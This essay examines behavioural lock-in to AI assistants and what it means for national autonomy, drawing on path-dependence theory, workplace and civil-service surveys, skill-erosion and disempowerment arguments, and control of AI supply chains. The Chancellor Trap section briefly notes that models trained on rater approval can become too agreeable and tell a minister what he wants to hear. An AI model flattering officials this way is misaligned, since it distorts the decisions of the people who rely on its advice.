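# Behavioural lock-in to AI tools and national autonomy

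## What behavioural lock-in means and how widely AI is used

Behavioural lock-in is the tendency of people and organisations to keep using a tool or way of working out of habit, learned routine or culture, even when leaving it would serve them better. Economists used the term long before there were AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write, search, summarise, code and advise on request. A handful of firms, nearly all in the United States or China, make the most capable assistants. Students, programmers and now ministries use them for mental work they once did themselves, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. The worry is that this habit becomes a dependence that a country cannot easily undo, and that the country then decides less for itself.

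### From typewriters to habits

The idea grew out of work by the economic historian Paul David, who asked in 1985 why typists still used the QWERTY layout of the 1870s when, by his account, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster (other economists have since disputed that it was). His answer was that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew QWERTY. Each new machine and typing course gave the next person a stronger reason to choose the same layout. David also noticed an asymmetry that matters a good deal for AI. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the hardware to typists' habits.

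The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this logic mathematically in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. For one newcomer, A is worth a + r × (number of earlier A adopters) and B is worth b + r × (number of earlier B adopters), where a and b reflect the newcomer's taste for each technology and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. While neither technology has a large lead, newcomers choose the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than (b − a)/r adopters, even a newcomer who prefers B will choose A, and so will everyone after that. A chance run of early adopters can determine which technology reaches such a lead first.

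Path dependence means that early choices make later choices in the same direction more likely. In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) apply a narrower version of the idea to organisations. Because history shapes every decision to some extent, they reserve the term for cases where positive feedback narrows the choice. An organisation starts with a wide range of options, then a decision sets off feedback that reduces them. Eventually one pattern dominates, and the organisation keeps reproducing it even when a more efficient alternative is available. The first decision can be large and deliberate. For example, Matsushita's deal with Hollywood studios to get films onto its VHS format was a deliberate move and the crucial step in beating Sony's Betamax. A government that gives one AI system to its whole civil service is also making a large, deliberate first decision.

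Two of the feedbacks in their account fit AI assistants well. With coordination effects, a routine becomes more useful as more colleagues follow it, as when a whole department shares the same prompts and templates. With learning effects, practice makes the familiar method easier relative to the alternatives. Sydow and colleagues treat lock-in inside an organisation as a matter of degree, because a manager can order staff to stop and staff can interpret a routine in their own way. That seems right for AI too, so it is usually better to ask how difficult and expensive it would be for a ministry to leave, and whether leaving is getting harder, than to ask whether it is locked in.

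Part of that cost is the switching cost, which is everything a user loses or must spend to change tools, including data left behind, relearning, recertification of the new system and effort. The rest is harder to itemise. In *Old habits die hard* (2004), Barnes, Gartland and Stack argued that the literature after David and Arthur had concentrated on technology and neglected a second kind of lock-in, in which the behaviour of the consumer or producer gets stuck. They named it behavioural lock-in and traced it to habit, organisational learning and culture. For example, if a new assistant can import every file and setting from the old one, most of the technical switching cost disappears, but the user may still keep using the old one.

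*A behavioral model of path dependency*, which draws on behavioural economics, describes how an inferior arrangement can persist because the people inside it, given their goals, would gain nothing by changing it. A department that meets its deadlines with AI drafts is arguably in this position. Its current managers would have to maintain the older skills, but the benefit would come, if ever, in an emergency under a later manager.

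### Three kinds of dependence

People who worry about "dependence on AI" may mean any of three things. Tool lock-in is attachment to one particular assistant or vendor when others are available. Loss of unaided ability means that a person or institution has become worse at doing a task without any AI. Foreign-supply dependence is reliance on AI that another country's firms or government can restrict, change or withdraw.

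Japan is a good case for distinguishing them because its dependence was mainly on foreign supply. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) reports that about 90% of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, and that nine in ten of those ran general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic, both American companies. Officials had had little time to lose skills. Even a year later, after the government had begun rolling out its own assistant platform, Gennai, only about one in ten of the officials who answered an official survey used it almost daily, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). Japan had also not settled permanently on one vendor. A July 2026 cabinet plan, reproduced by the country's Digital Agency in *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), calls for avoiding excessive dependence on particular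 vendors or underlying models.

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁) said in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) that it would select Japanese-developed models for Gennai to secure the country's autonomy in AI. It also wants officials to turn their know-how into "skills", reusable instructions for AI agents that ministries can share. If this plan succeeded, but every ministry ran on one Japanese model and the skills worked with no other, Japan would have replaced foreign-supply dependence with tool lock-in. If ministries could instead switch among five Japanese models in an afternoon, Japan would avoid both problems, but the loss of unaided ability would still be severe if nobody under forty could draft a briefing without one of the models.

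The two problems also need different remedies. Officials who rely on a domestic model can still fall out of practice, and keeping them in practice does not stop an export ban. An open-weight model, whose maker has published the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines, partly solves the supply problem because nobody abroad can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds. But the ministry may still need foreign chips to run it and a foreign firm to make the next version.

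All three differ from trusting AI too much. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates dependence, where a tool has become routine because it is useful, from overreliance, where the user trusts it beyond its capability. Overreliance is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Most of the 119 software practitioners surveyed for the paper described dependence. They used language models constantly because it saved time, and they kept checking the results. Some also turned to the model before documentation or colleagues, which the researchers read as a sign of overreliance. Signs of addiction were less common. The researchers classify dependence as "usually reversible" through a deliberate change of behaviour,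 but they take that from earlier literature, and their survey did not follow anyone who tried to stop.

### What national autonomy consists of

National autonomy here means a country's capacity to set its own aims, weigh its options, carry out its choice and revise it later. In pension policy, for example, a government decides how much poverty in old age it will tolerate and compares a later retirement age with higher contributions. It then has to pay the right amounts to millions of people every month, and notice and change course when the forecasts turn out wrong.

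AI can be used at each of these points, and the three dependences affect them differently. Withdrawal of a foreign service would do the most harm at the payment stage, where work would stop at once. Officials who had lost the ability to build or check a forecast would have trouble weighing the options, and more trouble revising the policy, because revision requires somebody to notice that the first answer was wrong. An assistant biased towards certain policies could influence the aims themselves, perhaps without anyone noticing. Tool lock-in looks like the mildest of the three on its own, since the country can still act, though with more difficulty.

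Autonomy is therefore different from self-sufficiency. A country that imports all its AI but could replace it within a month keeps most of its capacity to decide. A country loses part of that capacity if its officials can no longer judge the models' recommendations, even if it builds every chip and model at home. AI sovereignty is the degree of control a state has over the AI it uses, including chips, data centres, models, data and skills. It is a means to autonomy, but governments can buy a good deal of sovereignty without gaining much autonomy.

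### When a user stays and when a user leaves

A small model makes the reasoning more exact. Let V(A) be what tool A is worth to a user over a year, V(B) what the best alternative is worth, and S the switching cost. The user stays with A as long as

V(A) + S ≥ V(B).

A user is locked in when A is worth less than B but they stay because the difference is smaller than S. If A is better, the user has a good reason to stay and is not locked in. Habit adds to lock-in by making S seem larger than it is, or by keeping the user from comparing A and B at all.

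One alternative to using AI is to do the work unaided, but that alternative can lose value with disuse. Suppose, for illustration, that work with AI is worth 100 a year, unaided work is worth 80, switching costs 5, and unaided ability falls by 5% for each year of reliance. The most a supplier could extract before the user leaves is 100 + 5 minus the current value of unaided work. The supplier could extract this through higher prices, worse service, intrusive terms or, if a government backs the supplier, political concessions.

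| Years of reliance | Value of unaided work | Most a supplier could extract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 25 |
| 1 | 76 | 29 |
| 3 | about 69 | about 36 |
| 5 | about 62 | about 43 |
| 10 | about 48 | about 57 |

After five years the supplier's room for manoeuvre has grown from 25 to about 43, although the assistant is no better and the transition is no harder. The same figure measures the damage if the service vanishes. A user cut off at the start loses 20 in value and another 5 in adjusting. After five years the loss in value rises to about 38, while the loss from adjusting is still 5.

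Competition changes the first of these readings but not the second. If a rival assistant is worth 98 and switching to it also costs 5, no supplier can extract more than 7 from the user in any year, however much unaided ability the user has lost. The decline in ability then doesn't affect what the user pays, and it becomes apparent only when all the assistants become unavailable together, which could happen if they are based in the same foreign country. The main reason to distinguish tool lock-in from loss of ability is that a healthy market can cure the lock-in while ability continues to decline unobserved.

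The model also shows that people disagree about whether a given user is trapped because they use different standards. Suppose that after five years the supplier lets its assistant deteriorate until it is worth 70. A user with fresh skills would leave, since 70 + 5 is less than 80. A user with five years of disuse would stay, because their unaided work is now worth only 62. Staying is efficient given that user's present ability, but it is a loss compared with the ability they started with. Sydow and colleagues argue that calling a lock-in inefficient always implies a standard of comparison, and that whoever does so should state it.

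The 5% rate is an assumption, and real skills surely fade at different speeds. Retraining would restore part of the loss. If a course costing 4 brought unaided work back from 62 to 74, the most a supplier could extract would drop from 43 to 35, so even the option of retraining weakens the supplier's bargaining position. A widening gap between aided and unaided work does not prove that anyone has lost skill. If the assistant improved from 100 to 120 while the user's own ability stayed at 80, the most the supplier could extract would rise to 45, slightly more than the 43 reached after five years of decay.

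### How many people use AI, and how much

Roughly half of American employees have used AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. As of August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Other surveys found similar shares, and most of the differences probably come from what they asked. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that about 55% of workers had ever used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) put the share using it for work at least monthly at 45%, based on a survey of 38,375 adults.

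The share of working time spent using AI probably matters more for lock-in than the share of people who use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports estimates from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series, that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. Generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, which leaves the average worker a lot of time to practise working without it.

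Averages hide the heaviest users, however. Gallup found daily use at 44% in technology and 29% in finance, against 8% to 17% in the seven industries with the lowest use. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for over half of all the hours saved. If unaided ability is fading, the decline is likely to appear first among these workers. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. This is mild reassurance at best, because people are not very good at noticing a slow decline in their own abilities.

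AI use is more uneven among civil servants. In the British government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which had 343,961 respondents, 27% of staff in the median organisation said AI tools saved them an hour or more a week. The figure ranged from 22% at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions to 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In Australia, IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reported that 87% of government agencies use AI, based on a National Archives survey from late 2025, though an agency counts as a user whether ten of its staff or all of them have tried it.

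Japan's figures are the most recent and the most detailed. Of the 6,439 officials who answered the Digital Agency's survey in August and September 2026, 3,078 used Gennai at least weekly, including 669 who used it almost every day. Another 1,349 had never registered. When asked what had improved, nearly half of the weekly users chose an answer about producing first drafts quickly and having less of the burden of thinking from scratch. That answer closely describes cognitive offloading, and it concerns the stage of a task where an official decides what the problem is. The respondents may not be typical of the 180,000 officials in the government's trial, as 日本時事新聞 cautioned.

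Official platforms also account for only part of officials' AI use. Among the Japanese officials who rarely or never opened Gennai, 994 said one reason was that they constantly used another AI service. France has the same problem, possibly on a larger scale. In modernisation.gouv.fr's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026), 89% of responding officials said that they already used AI at work, and 55% said that they used tools outside the formal framework. The 89% is probably too high, since surveys about AI tend to attract people who use it, and the 55% is more informative. The French state was then testing its own assistant, with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). A government can procure a sovereign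 assistant and still depend on foreign ones that its employees use in their browsers, and this dependence will not appear in its procurement records.

These surveys cover AI at work and do not separately count personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which users connect to their own accounts so that the agent can act for them. Such agents are harder to replace than chatbots, whose users leave behind some old conversations when they switch. Changing agents means reconnecting each account, deciding again what the new agent may do with it, and teaching it preferences that the old one had learned over months.

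## The view that habitual reliance erodes a nation's capacity to decide

The most pessimistic view of AI dependence is that a country can lose its capacity to decide without anyone taking it away. Officials and citizens adopt AI assistants for convenience and soon use them out of habit, and the abilities they stop exercising fade. Ministries reorganise jobs and hiring around the assistants, and officials increasingly choose among options that an assistant drafted. Eventually the state still has the legal right to decide but can no longer check the systems it relies on, refuse their output or replace them.

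Different writers argue for different steps in this argument, and some steps are better supported than others. The writers cite surveys and experiments on habit and fading ability, but rely mainly on history and analogy for the changes inside institutions. The claim about what the state finally loses is almost entirely theoretical.

### From convenience to habit

*AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, divides the path from casual use to lock-in into four stages. A government department can pass through all of them without a minister deciding that it should depend on AI. People first experiment on their own initiative, usually with small jobs such as drafting emails. If this proves useful, it becomes a habit, and they move on to higher-stakes work without adding any oversight. Colleagues then come to expect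 the new routine, which makes other ways of working harder to adopt even when they are no worse. Finally, the organisation builds its processes and culture around the routine, and people's preference for the familiar keeps it in place.

The evidence mostly concerns the early stages. The team cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI, many of them with tools their employers had not approved. For the later stages, it draws on research on status quo bias and on the example of older technologies such as smartphones, which made constant checking normal within a decade. The team also called the following 6 to 18 months decisive, and most of that period has now passed. Yet the low rate of daily use among Japanese officials suggests that many government offices are still between experimenting with AI and using it habitually.

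Assistants that remember their users could speed this up. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) points out that chatbots used to forget everything between conversations, but newer assistants retain a user's preferences, style and long-term goals. Brcic proposes a "Network Effect 2.0", in which an assistant becomes more valuable to a person as it remembers more about them, even if few other people use it. Its value grows because each new memory can combine with all the earlier ones. With n memories, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. Ten memories make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while twenty make 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups. If value grew anything like the number of groups, a rival starting with no memories would have almost no chance of winning the user over.

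That seems much too strong, because most combinations of facts about a person are useless. An assistant gains nothing by connecting an official's taste for short paragraphs with her views on fishing quotas. Brcic calls the growth only potentially exponential, and leaves measuring it and the switching costs to future work. But even much slower growth would put a newcomer at some disadvantage.

Brcic fears the loss of "cognitive sovereignty", the ability of individuals, groups and nations to think for themselves and keep outside systems from substantially shaping their identity. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that an object can count as part of a person's mind if it plays an active role in their thinking. On that view, leaving an assistant that holds years of memories would feel like a "cognitive amputation". The effects could become national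 if a foreign company or government controlled these memories for millions of people, because it could nudge each person slightly and the nudges might add up to a change in votes or social norms.

Brcic's precedent is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target political advertisements. The precedent is weak because many political scientists doubt that the advertisements changed many votes. His argument is also mainly about tool lock-in and foreign supply, so it would hold even if users lost no skill. It would be much weaker if users could take their AI tool's memory of them to a competitor, as he recommends.

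### Losing the ability, and then the wish for it

The second link is the loss of the user's own competence. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of "autonomy surrender", in which people who hand over a task notice the result they gain but not the practice they lose. On this account, reliance depletes two things at different speeds. The attention available for active judgement recovers within hours, while the underlying competence erodes over weeks to years and needs sustained practice to rebuild. An official who has spent the morning approving AI summaries may need only a quiet hour before she can think a problem through, but if she has not built a budget forecast for four years, she will need to practise before she can do it well again.

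In this theory, competence holds up fairly well until reliance reaches a "surrender threshold", then drops sharply. Beyond the threshold, people face a "re-entry barrier". They become reluctant to work without the assistant, distrust their own judgement and find uncertainty hard to bear, and some can no longer do the task. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that relearning still takes time, which people may not have in an emergency.

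The threshold makes the theory testable. If skill decays with disuse alone, unaided performance should decline roughly steadily as reliance accumulates, and the researchers say that a strictly linear decline would falsify their account. But the test has to follow individuals. Suppose ten officials each keep their full ability for a time and then lose it all at once, the first after one year, the second after two, and so on. Their average ability falls linearly, by a tenth of its original level each year, although none of them declined gradually. A ministry that tracked only the average would wrongly conclude that its staff were losing their skills gradually.

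Nobody has yet located such a threshold. Margondai and colleagues cite studies of drivers, essay writers and colonoscopists to support the broader claim that disuse weakens ability, and call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive".

Margondai and colleagues also give three reasons why AI may be different from earlier tools, which raised similar fears without any collapse of human ability. Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and people later said similar things about the calculator and the search engine. The first reason is that writing took over memory and the calculator took over arithmetic, but an AI assistant can take over the judgement that people used those tools to inform. The second is that many AI companies profit from engagement, whereas no manufacturer designed a calculator to maximize the time people spent using it. The third is that a personalised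 assistant gets better at predicting its user while the user gets less practice. The first reason is the most convincing. The second fits a companion app better than an assistant that a ministry licenses, and the third, as Margondai and colleagues concede, does not apply to systems that keep no memory of their users.

The final stage in the theory is "preference inversion", in which people stop wanting the lost ability back. It requires three conditions at once: the person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and denies or discounts the loss. By this definition, an official who delegates her forecasts is being efficient if she could still produce a decent one herself, or if she could not but knows exactly what she has given up.

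Whether people recognise that they have lost a skill matters less for a country than it does for a psychologist. A treasury whose officials admit that they cannot forecast is as dependent on AI tools as one whose officials deny it. Denial mainly affects the politics. Democracies usually correct a decline in public services because somebody complains, and people who do not notice a loss will not complain about it or vote to fund the training that would reverse it.

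### When the draft becomes the decision

Fading skill in individuals becomes a national problem if the supply of practised people runs out, because a ministry can then no longer replace a forecaster who is out of practice with one who isn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, even before it can. The Behavioural Insights Team has a related worry about companies that use AI in place of entry-level staff. A department that stopped hiring junior analysts in 2027 might notice no problem for years, because its senior staff could still judge AI-written drafts. But by the early 2040s it would have hardly any mid-career staff who had ever written a draft themselves.

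*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two American law professors, puts the institutional case most strongly. It calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. These institutions pass expertise slowly from one generation to the next, and they rely on a hierarchy in which people at several levels can stop to reflect or object. The paper argues that AI removes both the apprenticeship and the chances to reflect or object. Its argument rests on sociological theory about what institutions need, and it predicts far more damage than anyone has yet observed.

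In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) explains how officials could lose control of decisions they still sign. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, and uses imperial China to show how a ruler can keep the first while losing the second. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. No emperor could read every document from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve the reply or replace it with his own. But writing his own meant working the matter out from the beginning, and in practice the draft usually became the decision.

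Under the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained power by choosing the order in which he saw them. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision. Niu sees a modern equivalent in software that searches a ministry's files and passes only the closest matches to a language model. An analyst who receives the top ten documents does not know what was left out. Developers also train models partly on what human raters approve of, which can make the models too agreeable, so a minister who hints at a favourite option may receive a memo that supports it.

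The incentive to sign without checking is easy to put in numbers. An official has a personal reason to check a draft only if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, L is what the error would cost the official, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that checking takes 40 minutes, one draft in twenty is wrong, and a mistake costs the official ten hours of trouble. The expected cost of not checking is 30 minutes, so the official signs. If the same mistake costs the state 100 hours, the state's expected loss is five hours and it would much rather the official had checked. Now suppose the assistant improves until only one draft in a hundred is wrong. The official's expected cost falls to six minutes, while the state's is still an hour, which is more than the 40 minutes that checking takes. A better tool has made checking even less attractive to the official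 although it is still worthwhile for the state. Blame widens the gap, because, as Niu notes, an official who overrides the system and errs takes full responsibility, while one who follows it can point to the system.

Niu also looked for evidence of this across countries between 2016 and 2024. States with greater capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. That fits the idea that smooth bureaucracies absorb failures before the public hears of them. But well-run states may also have fewer failures to begin with, and Niu presents the analysis only as a plausibility probe.

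### A state that cannot refuse, and may not need its citizens

Citizens can delegate decisions and still govern themselves, as they do when they elect representatives to make laws. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that this delegation is compatible with agency because courts, journalists, opposition parties and schools preserve the capacity to understand, criticise and replace the people in charge. The same can hold for AI without everyone being an expert, but some people must be able to build the systems and others to interpret them, those affected must be able to challenge the results, and institutions must be able to revise them.

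A state that lacks such people can keep all its legal powers and still be unable to use them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that can order a company to be transparent but cannot tell whether the company has complied. The problem is worse for poorer states that depend on infrastructure they do not control. A pensions ministry in this position could reject a forecast but would have nothing to replace it with, and it might be able to check one model's answer only by asking another model.

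Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that a state might stop responding to its citizens altogether. Governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second reason because we have never seen it absent. Workers pay taxes, police and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials apply the law with some discretion. If AI produced most of the wealth, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and governments would have less reason to invest in their citizens' education or health. Automated policing and surveillance would weaken the threat of revolt. Elections could continue while politicians turned to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing laws mean.

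This mechanism differs from the earlier links. People could keep all their skills and still lose influence because the state no longer needed them. It also changes whose autonomy is at stake, since such a state might be very good at setting and carrying out aims that are not its citizens' own.

The main evidence is an analogy with rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and depend less on taxing their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the analogy with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money generously on citizens while giving them little say. These two cases support a narrower conclusion about the loss of political voice. Norway is a harder case for the theory because it was already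 a democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that institutions may survive the money if they exist before it arrives.

The condition for all this is also some way off. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. American workers still use generative AI for only a small part of their working hours. Rapid progress could change both, but this is still a forecast.

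### Whether ordinary management can break the chain

Critics can accept that every link in the argument is possible and still reject its conclusion, because managers can intervene at each one. A ministry can require officials to write their own assessment before they see the AI's, keep hiring junior staff, and retain a second supplier. The conclusion also depends on all five links holding. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

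Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about gradual disempowerment. He argues that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds decline but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as people organising against technologies that threaten them. His examples run from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. A country that let its skills decline could then see the difference in one that had not. The Luddites are an awkward precedent, however, because the direct impact of such revolts was, as Jedlička concedes, often short-lived. People who have come to prefer delegation may also not revolt at all.

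Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects to Hartzog and Silbey's standard of comparison. In a 2026 review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz summarises Perlman's question to them as whether AI destroys institutions "compared to…what?" Real universities and courts already fail many people, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to compare imperfect AI help with no help. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits one application at a time. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he attributes to Hartzog and Silbey the view that the harms are features of the technology that better governance cannot fix. Their draft is a little less absolute, because they criticise the current design of AI systems and predict social dissolution "absent rules" to limit their spread, which implies that rules could help.

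Kulveit and colleagues reply to the managers that whoever slows down falls behind competitors. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning risks falling behind its rivals. If some countries gave up the gains from AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies might end up being those whose people had the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Protecting people in one area can also weaken their position in another. Government support for workers who have lost their jobs to AI protects their incomes but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

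This reply also undermines the 17% figure, which is based on the links being independent. If the same competitive pressure drives all five, they will tend to hold or fail together, and the chance of the whole chain could be much closer to 70%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how strong that pressure is, which varies a good deal between parts of a government. A pension ministry has no rival trying to win over its pensioners. It faces pressure to cut costs, but a parliament can choose to pay for slower work. Armed forces face rivals, but an army that cannot function when its systems fail does badly in war, so commanders have their own reason to make soldiers practise without those systems.

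The reply is most persuasive where the savings are immediate and the damage takes years to appear, as in long-range forecasting and training junior staff. A department that cuts its trainees will look more efficient at every annual review than departments that keep theirs, until it needs the experienced staff those trainees would have become.

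## The view that control of supply matters more than habit

Many writers on AI sovereignty argue that a state loses autonomy only when somebody outside it can cut off a tool it relies on, alter the tool or inspect what passes through it. In their view, habitual reliance is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because every modern state relies on tools that its officials could not replace with their own labour. Governments stopped calculating pensions by hand decades ago, for example, and hardly anyone thinks they lost their independence as a result.

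Satellite navigation is a useful comparison. Ships and aircraft worldwide came to depend on GPS, which the American military runs. European governments responded by building their own satellite system, Galileo, rather than by trying to reduce the use of satellite navigation.

Withdrawal and alteration interfere directly with a country's decisions. Inspection is subtler, because a foreign government that can read a ministry's files may learn before trade talks begin how much the country will concede.

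Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, says that what matters is "the locus of control, not the source of technology". A government that can use AI only under one vendor's terms of service is renting access, and people elsewhere can change the terms. Turobov argues that a state which controls its own data and infrastructure can audit the algorithms in its hospitals and welfare offices, keep sensitive records under its own law and change suppliers. It also has more say over technical standards and can combine foreign systems with domestic ones. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is less ambitious. It accepts that dependence on the two AI superpowers is unavoidable and looks for ways smaller countries can still control how they use the technology.

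The best reason for putting supply ahead of habit is that a supplier, or the government behind it, can choose when to cut off access. Skills fade over years without anyone choosing when, whereas a hostile government could wait for a crisis. There are small precedents. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026). Microsoft said it never suspended its services to the court itself. In June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for a time. It is much less certain that Washington would ever cut off a whole allied government, and Matthias Bauer, a trade economist quoted in the briefing, is "highly sceptical" that it would.

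### Who controls each layer

AI supply has five main layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, the models, and the applications that officials use.

Even the United States does not control the supply of specialised AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a market bulletin from the bank MUFG, puts its share at over 80%. But Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them, and Chatham House identifies the Dutch company ASML as the world's only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips.

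Ownership of data centres is more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American companies known as hyperscalers, together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. MUFG puts China's share at 15%, probably because it counts by country rather than by owner. Epoch AI's figure for China also excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, so a ministry that buys from either also relies indirectly on companies such as Microsoft or Amazon.

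Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is slightly less than the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* reported for the same three companies a year earlier. SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all American, have joined the leading providers. Together with Oracle and Salesforce, they bring the American share to at least 74%, while Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, has 4%. Customers worried about the American government therefore have hardly any more choice than before, although those worried about one company's prices do have more.

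*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that American firms developed over 70% of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Applications are more dispersed and harder to count. India's Sarvam, for example, sells voice assistants that run on its own models, but many national applications send their users' questions to another developer's model.

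Those who control supply can act faster at some layers than at others. Chips that a ministry already owns keep working under an export ban, although they age and the ministry cannot buy more. A cloud provider can close an account the same day. The developer of a closed model can alter it without telling customers exactly what changed, which nobody can do to an open-weight model that a ministry runs on its own machines. Largely for this reason, Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better than reliance on closed ones, though still a form of dependence.

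Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, conclude that almost no country can fully control every layer. They treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make independent decisions about AI. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependence layer by layer, works on the parts it can realistically change, and spreads the rest across several partners with compatible systems.

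Where a country falls on this spectrum depends a good deal on the measure. Tanner and colleagues rate the member states of the European Union as leaders in every layer except computing hardware, but also report that Europe imports over 80% of its technology stack. Both can be true, because a country can lead the world in technical standards and still have to stop work when a foreign cloud provider closes its account. The import figure is more relevant to the risk of being cut off.

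### Four strategies for middle powers

Chatham House offers middle powers four strategies: specialise, align, share or hedge.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain and make itself indispensable there, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. It can then trade what others need for guaranteed access to models or computing power. Chatham House advises governments to pick one or two niches where they already have strengths and to block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. As a warning, it cites DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. But nobody can say which niches will matter in the 2030s, or which companies will be as important then as ASML is now.

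Alignment means committing to American or Chinese technology in return for access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates has used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Such deals can separate ownership from control. Under a 2024 agreement that Tanner and colleagues describe, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft controls its operation.

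Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for countries that align with a superpower. The state puts the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them. It works out what it is giving up, monitors changes in the risks and keeps a way to leave the arrangement. It also keeps enough technical staff at home to evaluate the foreign systems it uses. A written guarantee still depends on the superpower's willingness to honour it, and Chatham House calls alignment a bet. The idea is also useful for other strategies, because a country with three foreign suppliers needs to know what each of them could do to it.

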